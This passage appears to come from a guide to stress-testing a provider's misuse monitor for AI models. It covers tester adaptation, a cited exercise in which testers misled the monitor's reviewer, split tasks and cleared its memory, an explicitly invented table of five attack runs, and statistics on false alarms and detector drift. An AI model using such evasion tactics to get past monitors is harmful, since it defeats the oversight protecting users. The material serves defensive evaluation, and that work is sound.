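4. Include the harmless users most likely to cause false alarms, such as developers who send thousands of queries, security researchers, people who reword refused questions, and companies with many users on one account.
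5. Let testers study the monitor and adapt to it, then give the revised version to testers who had no part in the revisions.
6. Repeat the test without stored histories, to measure the protection for customers with zero data retention.

The two-month exercise by Brown and colleagues is a good model for the fifth step. Testers worked in isolated copies of the monitor, so that one person's attempts didn't affect another's results. The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead its reviewer, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Testers in that exercise could clear the monitor's memory, but they should not be able to do so during the final measurement.

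For each attack, testers should record how many queries it takes to reach the first flag, the alarm, the start of enforcement and the first harmful answer. They should continue the attack after it succeeds, so that the results include late alarms. The table shows five invented runs.

| Run | First flag | Alarm | Enforcement | First harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query 2 | Query 6 | Query 7 | None |
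| 2 | None | None | None | Query 1 |
| 3 | Query 3 | Query 9 | Query 12 | Query 11 |
| 4 | Query 1 | Query 8 | Query 9 | Query 4 |
| 5 | Query 4 | Query 40 | Query 41 | None |

The monitor raised an alarm in four of the five runs (80% recall), but the alarm came before any harmful answer in only three, and enforcement prevented a harmful answer in only two. The average alarm came at about query 16, although three of the four came by query 9. That average leaves out run 2, which had no alarm. A report on such a test should therefore give the full range of results for each type of attack, list missed attacks separately, and give the share of attacks that had succeeded after 1, 5, 10, 100 and more queries.

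A test of the monitor should also record whether a failed query got past the filter. Wang and colleagues separate the share of attacks that pass a safeguard from the share that obtain a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse a request that its filter has allowed. A monitor that looks effective with a model that often refuses harmful requests might do much worse with one that refuses fewer of them.

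The report should cover false alarms in the same detail, giving both the rate per query and the share of harmless accounts that receive each response in a month, with heavy users shown separately. Confirming a very low rate requires a large sample. If a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. So even if a hundred attacks all fail, the true success rate could be about 3%, and confirming a false positive rate below 0.0066% would take about 45,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

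Results from even a careful test go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. A provider should therefore repeat the test with recent attacks, and again whenever it changes the target model, the filters or the rules for suspending accounts.
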